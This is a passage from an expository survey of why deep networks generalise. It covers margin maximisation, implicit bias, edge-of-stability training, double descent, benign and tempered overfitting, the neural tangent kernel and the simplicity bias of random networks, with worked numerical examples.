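*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), and L is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest output margin in the training set by ‖w‖^L to get a normalised margin. Once the loss L(w) is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, the smoothed version is ln(1/L(w))/‖w‖^L, which approaches the exact normalised margin as the weights grow.

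They also proved that the weights approach the direction of a stationary point of the problem of minimising ½‖w‖² while keeping every training margin at 1 or more. At a stationary point, also called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, no small change to the weights reduces their norm, to first order, without breaking a constraint. This is enough to prove that the margin is the largest possible for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network.

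A network with two weights and the output w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ shows why. Its only training example is x = (3, 1), with a positive label. The normalised margin is largest, at 3, when w₂ is zero. Setting w₁ to zero instead gives a margin of only 1, but this is also a stationary point. Raising w₁ from zero to a small δ adds only 3δ² to the output, which a first-order test cannot detect. If w₁ starts at exactly zero, gradient descent never changes it, because its gradient is proportional to w₁ itself. Any other starting value of w₁ would grow until it dominated, so this failure is easy to avoid. In larger networks, the theorem also allows local maxima of the margin, which a small change in the weights would not escape.

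The theorem covers only the part of training after the network has fitted its data, when most of its predictions may already be fixed. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. But Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin kept rising when they trained a convolutional network on MNIST with ordinary step sizes, whether or not the network had bias terms.

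The optimiser also affects which margin grows. Soudry and colleagues give a simple dataset on which Adam, a popular method that scales each weight's step separately, does not converge to the same separator as gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalises Lyu and Li's result to a family of steepest-descent methods, each of which favours a margin based on its own measure of the weight vector's length.

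### Products of weights and low rank

The architecture also changes the bias. Suppose the same two-weight network is trained to output 1 on the input (3, 1), with both weights starting at 0.001. Under gradient flow, each weight grows in proportion to its own size times its input, so w₁ grows exponentially at three times the rate of w₂. When the network fits the label, w₁ is about 0.577 and w₂ is only about 0.008. The network computes roughly x₁/3, with almost no contribution from the second input, whereas ordinary linear regression gives 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂. Both models are linear in the input, but multiplying weights together makes the network's solution sparse.

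Something similar happens in matrix completion, the task of filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones. If the table is written as a product of two matrices, the model is a two-layer linear network, which can be fitted to the known entries by gradient descent. According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and co-authors conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent with tiny steps, starting very close to zero, finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm that matches the known entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Minimising it tends to produce a matrix of low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few rows.

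Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that gradient descent does not always favour solutions that minimise a norm. On some natural matrix-completion problems, its implicit bias drives every norm towards infinity. They suggested that it minimises rank instead.

A two-by-two table shows how keeping the norm small can conflict with keeping the rank low. Suppose the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry is missing. Filling the gap with 0 gives the smallest norm. But the table with rows (1/ε, 1) and (1, ε) has rank one, since its second row is ε times its first, and it matches the known entries except the bottom-right one, which is off by ε. As ε shrinks, the fit improves and the filled-in entry grows without limit. An algorithm that keeps the rank near one while reducing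 the error will therefore make every norm grow.

Razin and Cohen report experiments in which the low-rank tendency extends to some nonlinear networks, and they suggest that it may be the key to generalisation in deep learning. Their theorem rules out a single norm that describes the bias on every problem, but it does not show that norms are misleading on typical problems.

### Large steps and flat solutions

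Most of these results assume very small steps, but practical training uses larger ones, which restrict where gradient descent can stop. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A step of size η replaces θ with (1 − ηλ)θ, which is smaller in magnitude only if λ is less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ shrinks towards zero. If it is 21, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, and after 50 steps θ is more than a hundred times larger. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, so gradient descent cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

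Networks reach this limit in practice. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) describes experiments, published in 2021, in which Cohen and co-authors trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch gradient descent. Sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, then hovered around that value while the loss oscillated but fell overall. Cohen's group called this the edge of stability. Random batches cannot have caused the oscillation, because every step used all 5,000 images.

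Large steps can also stop a network from fitting noise. Wu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 30 noisy points along a curve, using squared loss and no regularisation. As they raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.5, the fitted function had fewer linear pieces. They also present a theorem that, for networks with a single input, low sharpness limits how much the function can bend, except near the edges of the data. A function that passes through every noisy point must bend so much that gradient descent could settle on it only with extremely small steps.

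In this account, the network generalises because it does not memorise. The account is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels with ordinary training settings. The loss function may explain part of the discrepancy. In logistic regression with inputs of bounded length, the curvature is at most about as large as the loss, so any solution that separates the data becomes flat as its weights grow, and the limit of 2/η on curvature no longer excludes it. Wu and colleagues add that low sharpness alone does not guarantee generalisation with logistic loss, even for networks with a single input.

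In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) studied how large steps affect the low-norm bias. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent from the same small initial weights to the same training loss, varying only the step size. Most were small fully connected networks trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they also tried convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

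They found an abrupt change at a critical step size, about 2 divided by the highest sharpness along gradient flow's path to the same loss. Below it, the step size hardly affected the final network's norm or sharpness. Above it, larger steps gave lower sharpness but, overall, larger weights. Networks trained below the critical step size had low norms but never the best test error. In some settings, such as MNIST with squared loss, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size and rose again beyond it. Test error did not follow this U-shape on CIFAR-10 with squared loss.

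To explain the conflict, Matveev and colleagues analysed the network with output Σwᵢ²xᵢ, trained on one example. Suppose the true rule is to add the two inputs, so the training input (3, 1) has the label 4. A solution must satisfy 3w₁² + w₂² = 4, and its sharpness is 4(9w₁² + w₂²). The table compares three solutions. The last column is the mean squared error on new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, ignoring label noise.

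| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 48 | 1.11 |
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The true rule has neither the smallest norm nor the lowest sharpness. Steps smaller than 2/48, or about 0.042, allow gradient descent to reach the smallest-norm solution. A step of 0.05 lowers the sharpness limit to 40 and pushes training towards the true rule. Much larger steps would in principle favour the flattest solution, which is the worst of the three, but in the paper's version of this model gradient descent diverges before reaching it. Matveev and colleagues suggest this may be why the U-shape does not always appear.

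Matveev and colleagues conclude that neither low norm nor low sharpness is enough to explain generalisation. Their experiments support this for full-batch training of fairly small networks, but they did not test SGD or Adam. The experiments also suggest that the most precise theorems, which cover very small steps, describe a regime in which networks do not generalise best. Researchers still dispute whether flatness predicts generalisation at all.

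### Noise that does not reach test predictions

The preprint *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) examines how errors on the training set affect predictions elsewhere, rather than which weights training selects. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's training outputs with respect to its weights, and let r be the vector of training errors, outputs minus labels. With squared loss, gradient flow changes the weights in proportion to −Jᵀr. Any part of r that gives zero when multiplied by Jᵀ does not change the weights, so it cannot change any prediction.

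For example, suppose the same photograph appears twice in the training set, with labels 1 and −1. Any change of weights moves both outputs equally. Once the network predicts 0, the two errors cancel in the gradient, and the disagreement between the labels has no further effect. J changes during training, so Litman and Guo add up its effects over the whole run. They use "reservoir" for the directions of training output in which training never reduces the loss, and "signal channel" for the rest. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction.

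This is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumption about the data and holds for random labels as well as real ones. It describes a training run afterwards but does not predict, before training, how much of the noise will end up in the reservoir. It also explains little about networks that memorise. With squared loss, error in the reservoir stays in the training outputs, so a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no error there, and the noise it fitted must have passed through the signal channel.

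They also show, again for squared loss, that the change in test predictions over a run is an exact linear function of the change in training outputs. They checked this on a network whose tangent kernel, JJᵀ, changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, so the network did not behave like a linear model with fixed features. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. But computing the linear function requires derivatives at the test inputs throughout the run, so this result too only describes training that has already happened.

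Their argument about noise inside the signal channel does make a prediction. The gradient on a random batch is an average gradient plus a fluctuation that depends on which examples were drawn. A steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, whereas independent fluctuations mostly cancel. After 10,000 steps, pushes of size 1 in the same direction move a weight by 10,000, while pushes in random directions typically move it by about 100. Let T be the step size η times the number of steps, b the batch size and n the number of training examples. Constants aside, a direction that carries real signal changes test predictions by an amount proportional to T, and a pure-noise direction by at most about

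T/√n + √(ηT/b).

The T/√n term arises because noise in a finite training set does not average out completely. It grows with T, so longer training does not remove it. With 50,000 examples, it is about 220 times smaller than the signal.

This result needs much stronger assumptions than the identities do. The network's outputs must vary smoothly with its weights, which, strictly speaking, excludes ReLU networks, and the batch fluctuations must be bounded. Most importantly, replacing any two training examples must change the relevant gradients by only about 1/n. A training process that depends so little on individual examples is already close to one that generalises, so this assumption takes for granted much of what needs explaining.

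Litman and Guo also derive a training rule, which updates a weight only if its average gradient is large enough relative to how much the gradient varies between examples. On a modular-division task, a small transformer reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps with this rule and 29,450 with AdamW, a standard version of Adam. This is good evidence that separating signal from noise can help training, but weaker evidence that ordinary training, which lacks the rule, generalises for the same reason.

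### Counterexamples from convex optimisation

Some theorists doubt that implicit bias will provide a general explanation. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that such an explanation may be very hard to find, or may not exist.

In 2020, Livni and co-authors studied implicit bias in convex optimisation, where every local minimum is a global minimum and the theory is far better understood than for deep networks. They constructed problems on which SGD generalises although no single penalty, fixed independently of the data source, explains which solutions it picks. Another of their constructions rules out a broad class of penalties that may depend on the data source, including many based on norms. They argue that if implicit bias cannot explain generalisation even in this simple setting, it is unlikely to explain it fully in deep networks.

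Defenders can reply that SGD generalises in the convex setting for another reason. If it passes through the data only once, each step uses a new example, so on average it moves directly downhill on the expected loss for new data. This requires no preference among fitting solutions. The argument no longer applies when deep networks train on the same examples many times until they fit them all, as they often do. Something else must then explain why they reach solutions that predict well rather than ones that fit equally well but predict badly.

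The counterexamples also do not rule out a bias that helps networks generalise only with particular architectures and data. The maximum-margin theorem describes a bias of this kind exactly for linear classifiers. In deep networks, however, the bias depends on the optimiser, the step size, the loss and how the weights combine, so predicting a network's test error from its implicit bias would require knowing all of these and the structure of the data.

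## The view that fitting noise is harmless in high dimensions

For linear regression, but not yet for deep networks, theorists know which solution gradient descent reaches and can calculate how well it predicts. The solution is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The calculation shows when a model can fit noisy labels exactly with little harm to its predictions on other inputs. Noise here means the part of a label that the input does not determine, such as a labelling mistake.

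### Double descent

The textbook curve of test error against model size is U-shaped, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise in the training set. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data. They found that test error fell again beyond this threshold, and named the pattern double descent.

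Their simplest experiment used two-layer networks whose first layer stayed at its random starting values, so training only set the output weights. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with different numbers of these random features and, when many solutions fitted the data, chose the one with the smallest norm. Test error followed the usual U-shaped curve up to 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. The weight norm also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell, because extra features allow smaller weights to fit the same data. In a one-dimensional example with 10 data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 cut the rescaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve look smoother.

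The same pattern appeared in random forests and in networks with one fully trained hidden layer. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, the networks' threshold was at about 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), or one weight per example per class. Counting the same way, Belkin and colleagues estimated that ImageNet might require a billion weights, which would put many ImageNet networks on the classical side of the threshold. That estimate looks too high, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with a small fraction of that many weights.

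Belkin and colleagues credit several earlier groups with seeing the transition in neural networks. One group compared it to jamming, the point at which loose particles lock together. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the second descent because they usually worked with small, fixed sets of features or added regularisation, which flattens the peak.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the pattern in modern deep networks, including during training, as the number of passes through the data grows. To cover both cases, the paper defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It conjectured that raising this complexity reduces test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may increase it when the two are close. Adding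 training examples can therefore make a network worse if it brings the training set close to the largest size the network can fit.

Label noise makes the effect much stronger. Nakkiran and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, in one set of runs that *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces. The peak rises with the share of wrong labels, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). Stopping training early weakens the peak, and *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that, with early stopping, Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt. Practitioners who use clean data and stop early may never see a peak. This is one reason *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) considers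 double descent irrelevant in practice, though useful for the research it has prompted.

### Why the error peaks

A model at the threshold can fit its data in only one way, which may require large weights. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both labels should be 0, but noise makes the second one 0.1. With two weights, the only exact fit is (0, 1), so a small labelling error produces a large weight. If we add a third feature, which is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm fit is about (0, 0.01, 0.1), a tenth as long.

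Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the resulting test error. In their simplest model, each label is β·x plus noise of variance s², where β is the true weight vector and r² its squared length. The features are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. As both numbers grow with g held fixed, the squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new labels, approaches

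s²g/(1 − g) if g < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) if g > 1.

The s² terms come from fitted noise, and they grow without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. The r² term comes from missed signal. The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the training inputs, and n inputs span only n of the p dimensions, so on average the solution captures a share 1/g of the squared length of β. The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, so a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

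| Parameters per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total error | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The table reproduces double descent, including the harm from extra data. With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 91 raises the error from 0.75 to 2.59, and 200 examples bring it down to 0.25. Without noise there is no peak. (Clean labels do not guarantee this in practice, because any signal that the features cannot represent acts like noise.)

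But the second descent never reaches the error of the small model. Its lowest error is 0.75, at g = 2, and every model with g below 0.75 does better. At g = 10, the noise does almost no harm, but the model has lost nine-tenths of the signal. Extra parameters alone therefore cannot explain why large networks predict well. Hastie and colleagues also show that, with isotropic features, ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the training loss, beats the exact fit at every g if the penalty is well tuned.

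Large models do best when the data have more structure. In another of their models, the labels depend on a few hidden variables and each feature is a noisy measurement of those variables, so every extra feature adds information about the signal. For natural choices of the settings, the error keeps falling as g grows beyond 1 and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. For very large g, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero, so an exact fit is optimal. Similarly, in the linear example where Wilson finds double descent, each feature is the label plus independent noise, so a model with more features can average away more of that noise.

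### Where the noise goes

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition under which a minimum-norm fit is nearly as accurate as the best linear predictor. It depends on the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they describe the rest by two effective ranks:

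rₖ = (Σλᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², with all sums over i > k.

If the remaining directions are m equally strong ones, both ranks equal m. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are smaller.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. The first k* directions count as strong and the others as weak. Up to constant factors, the error due to noise is

s² · (k*/n + n/R_k*).

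The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound of this form, so a large effective rank among the weak directions is necessary as well as sufficient. If no suitable k* lies below some fixed fraction of n, fitting the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of s² to the error. r₀ must also be small compared with n for the fit to keep the signal.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. The strong and weak directions each have a total variance of 10, so r₀ is only 20. After the first 10 directions, both effective ranks are 100,000. The formula gives 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, so fitting the noise exactly adds only about 2% of the noise variance to the error, up to constants.

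This works because the weak parts of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The weak part of an input has a squared length of about 10, while the weak parts of two different inputs typically have an inner product of about 0.03. To fit an error of size 1 in one label, the model can add a tenth of that example's weak part to its weights. This changes the prediction on that example by 1 and the prediction on a typical new input by about 0.003. The changes from 1,000 examples have random signs, so on a new input they add up to about 0.1. The square of this, 0.01, is the term n/R_k*. The other term, k*/n, is the error that noise causes along the strong directions, as in ordinary regression. The added weights barely affect predictions on typical inputs, but an attacker could still exploit them by changing an input along the weak directions.

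Isotropic features have the same variance in every direction, so the same effective rank would have to be both large to absorb noise and small to preserve signal. This is why the minimum-norm fit did badly at every g above 1 in the table.

Bartlett and colleagues found that benign overfitting is unusual in infinitely many dimensions with a fixed distribution. If the variances λₖ are proportional to 1/k^α, no value of α works. They must fall off almost exactly as 1/k, with an extra logarithmic factor that just keeps their sum finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in finitely many dimensions, provided there are far more dimensions than the n examples. Even if the main variances fall off very fast, adding a small, equal variance in every direction is enough, as long as the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

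### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In practice, the dimension of the inputs does not grow with the training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, however many images are collected. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore asked what happens to the test error as the number of examples from a fixed data source goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing. It is tempered if the error settles between these extremes. A familiar method that overfits in this tempered way copies the label of the nearest training example, even when that label is wrong.

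They derived conditions for all three classes in kernel regression, which fits a linear model on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. The method needs only the kernel K(x, x′), the inner product of the features of two inputs. If the variances of the features along their principal directions fall off as 1/i^α with α > 1, the squared error of an exact fit, including the noise in the test labels, approaches αs², where s² is the noise variance. The fitted noise therefore adds (α − 1)s². For kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks, the extra error is about s²/d on data of dimension d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. For a Gaussian kernel, whose variances fall off much faster, overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

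Real networks were tempered when trained to an exact fit. Mallinar and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of wrong labels. As the training set grew, test error levelled off above the best possible value, and each extra percentage point of wrong labels added roughly one point of test error. Networks were tempered even on an artificial task in which every true label was the same. When trained to fit slightly noisy labels exactly, they did not learn to give that one answer everywhere.

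Networks whose training was stopped early came close to benign behaviour. In telling photographed 0s from 1s, their test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with considerable label noise. In a regression experiment, a network's test error came close to the best possible value early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. The claim that fitting noise is harmless is therefore too strong for the networks tested. Early-stopped networks do well because they leave most of the noise unfitted, and fitting it with further training raises test error. All the datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

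*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the difference in terms of information. Any model that fits every label exactly must store all the noise in those labels, so benign and tempered models differ only in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, an exact fit has to store about 0.47 bits of noise per example. Under the simple finite-class compression bound, a description of that length already allows a generalisation gap of 40 points. A benign model's gap would be only 10 points, since it would disagree with new labels only where those labels are wrong. A bound of this kind therefore cannot be used to show that overfitting is benign, however well one compresses the model.

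Tempered overfitting may still explain why memorising does little damage on standard benchmarks, if the harm is proportional to the noise and few labels are wrong. But it does not explain how networks learn the signal. The linear theory assumes that the signal already lies along the strong directions of the features, and a theory of deep networks has to explain what those features are and why they suit the task.

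### The neural tangent kernel

One answer comes from very wide networks, which can behave almost exactly like linear models. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be its random starting weights. If training changes the weights only slightly, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is still a complicated function of the input but a linear function of the weights. The features are the derivatives ∇f(x; θ₀), and training leaves them unchanged. The inner product of these features for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel.

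The linear approximation becomes more accurate as a network gets wider. In the standard scaling for this theory, the output of a network with m hidden units is a sum over the units divided by √m, so a small change to one weight changes the output by about 1/√m of that amount. To change the output by 1, training can move m weights by about 1/√m each. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, compared with a starting size of about 1. The curvature that the linear approximation ignores contributes about 1/√m in total, which vanishes as the network grows. In this lazy regime, the internal features barely change. In the limit of infinite width, gradient descent on the squared loss amounts to kernel regression with the tangent kernel. For ReLU networks, that kernel's variances fall off as a power of i, so the theorem of Mallinar and colleagues predicts tempered overfitting, which they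 observed.

Hastie and colleagues explain that applying the regression formulas to a network requires two assumptions. First, the network must train lazily, which depends on its width and on the scaling of its outputs and starting weights. Second, replacing the features ∇f(x; θ₀) with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances must not change the test error. Researchers call this universality and have confirmed it in several examples, but it does not hold for every network and data source. Hastie and colleagues verified it for one kind of random nonlinear feature. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem requires inputs built from independent components, so it does not cover the tangent kernel.

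Laziness is the more doubtful assumption for practical networks. In Litman and Guo's experiment, for example, the tangent kernel changed substantially during training. A network that changes its features can create strong directions that suit the task, which no model with fixed features can do.

### Fluctuations in the data, and claims about language models

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024; published in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2026) traces both the peak and the absorption of noise in these linear models to random differences between the covariances in a finite training set and those in the whole data source. On average, a model trained on the finite set with a given ridge penalty behaves as if it had the true covariances and a different, usually larger, penalty. This change is called renormalisation,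 after the method physicists use to replace small-scale fluctuations with adjusted constants.

An overparameterised model has such an effective penalty even if nobody adds one. In the notation of Mallinar and colleagues, an exact fit has the effective penalty κ that solves

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

Each term in the sum is the share of one direction's signal that the model learns. In the example with 10 strong and 100,000 weak directions, κ is about 0.01. The model learns 99% of the signal in each strong direction and 1% in each weak one.

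With isotropic features of variance 1, κ equals g − 1, which explains the second half of the table. Just past the threshold, at g = 1.1, the effective penalty is only 0.1, too weak to keep the noise out of the learned weights. At g = 2 it is 1, the best compromise for an exact fit in this range. At g = 10 it is 9, so strong that the model learns only a tenth of each true weight. Fluctuations therefore regularise large models, but they also cause the overfitting at the peak. Atanasov and colleagues also study random-feature models, where the random choice of features adds its own fluctuations. These can limit accuracy even when there are many more parameters than examples.

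Press reports made larger claims. The headline of Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* declares a puzzle about language models solved, although the article presents the work as a possible explanation. It describes a simplified neural network in which fluctuations in the training data stabilise learning and prevent overfitting. But the model is a form of linear regression, and whether the fluctuations help or hurt depends on the variances and on g. Fitting every data point exactly is also not the obvious problem for large language models if they train on many more tokens than they have weights, as in Finzi and colleagues' worked example.

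The regression model does help explain scaling laws, in which a language model's loss falls as a power law as it gets more weights or data. It shows that these laws can arise without depth or learned features. If the variances of the features and the true weights follow power laws, the test error does too, and one can calculate its exponent from theirs. The regression model does not explain why text would give a network such features, or how the exponents change if the features change during training.

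Reproducing a scaling law is also weak evidence for any one mechanism, because different toy models can do it. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes one in which the loss comes from packing many concepts into too few dimensions, so that their representations overlap. The model predicts that this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width, an exponent of 1, and the measured exponent in open language models was 0.91. In insalutenews.it's *Dalla gravità di Newton all'IA* (2026), Atanasov recalls that scaling laws for planetary orbits came before Newton's theory of gravity, and the article suggests that deep learning may still be at that earlier stage.

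## The view that most weight settings that fit the data generalise

The regression theory concerns one particular solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The volume hypothesis is that almost all the weight settings that fit real data also predict well on new data, so it hardly matters which one training reaches. In principle, this can be tested by a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, discards the draw if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeats until a draw fits. The procedure uses no gradients and does not favour any setting that fits over another. If the resulting networks still generalise, the reason must lie in the architecture and the data.

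The volume of a set of weight settings is its probability under the distribution the weights are drawn from, usually normal or uniform over a fixed range. In high dimensions, volumes can differ enormously. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. With the 1.6 million weights of the small Inception, a region only 1% wider in every direction has about 10^6,900 times the volume. The hypothesis is true only if the large regions generalise.

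### Random networks compute simple functions

Even a single neuron with random parameters tends to compute simple functions. Suppose it has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with all three parameters drawn from a standard normal distribution. Six of the functions it can compute depend on at most one input: always 0, always 1, and copying or reversing either input. Each comes up in about 10.8% of draws. Another eight functions give one combination of inputs a different output from the other three, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Each of those comes up in about 4.4% of draws. A single neuron cannot compute the two remaining functions, which test whether the inputs are equal or different.

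Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions from inputs to a yes-or-no output. The network can compute almost all of these functions. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

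The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. If this holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the result.

The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if a compression program can build the string from a few repeated patterns. They explain the result with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

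P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of function f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The reasoning is that at most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Given the architecture, one can list them and identify any of them by its place in the list, which takes about 10 bits. A common function therefore always has a short description. The bound does not prove that any function is common, so the bias itself rests on the experiments.

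The same pattern appeared, with a different measure of complexity, when they drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. But to get a guarantee for trained networks, they had to assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. This assumption is disputed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that gradient training generalised better than random sampling, by a margin that usually shrank as the training set grew.

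### Offsetting the number of complex functions

Simple functions can each be far more probable than complex ones and still be unlikely as a group, because there are so few of them. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits.

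*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that the factors nearly cancel in ordinary networks. Earlier work, including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good performance. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by using tanh units, whose output rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. In a deep tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer, which makes the network's function more irregular.

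They used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem. With weights of standard deviation 1, random draws gave a nearly flat distribution over complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, most draws gave complex functions, although each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Even a bias this large towards simple functions can therefore be too weak to make most draws simple.

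Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs exactly, and tested them on the other 64. 2⁶⁴ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with small initial weights made far fewer test errors than those with large ones. They also usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the networks with large initial weights usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, so the bias towards simple functions helps only if the target is simple.

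They also capped complexity by discarding any solution above a chosen limit. Once the limit was higher than the target's complexity, raising it further steadily increased the error of the learner that picks at random, but hardly affected the strongly biased network. The network's behaviour is a measured example of Wilson's soft inductive bias.

Larger initial weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, which might explain the worse results. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this objection with a calculation that uses no information about gradient descent. A function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, so a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. They multiplied this probability by how often random weights give functions of each complexity. The product closely predicted the complexity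 of the functions that SGD found for both kinds of network.

They could not repeat this check on images. When the initial weights were larger, fully connected networks trained to fit 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images exactly had higher test error, and random draws on MNIST gave more complex functions. But without the prediction, the higher error could also have come from a change in the path of gradient descent.

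Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why overparameterised networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They expect the features learned during SGD to help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

### Counting copies of a small network

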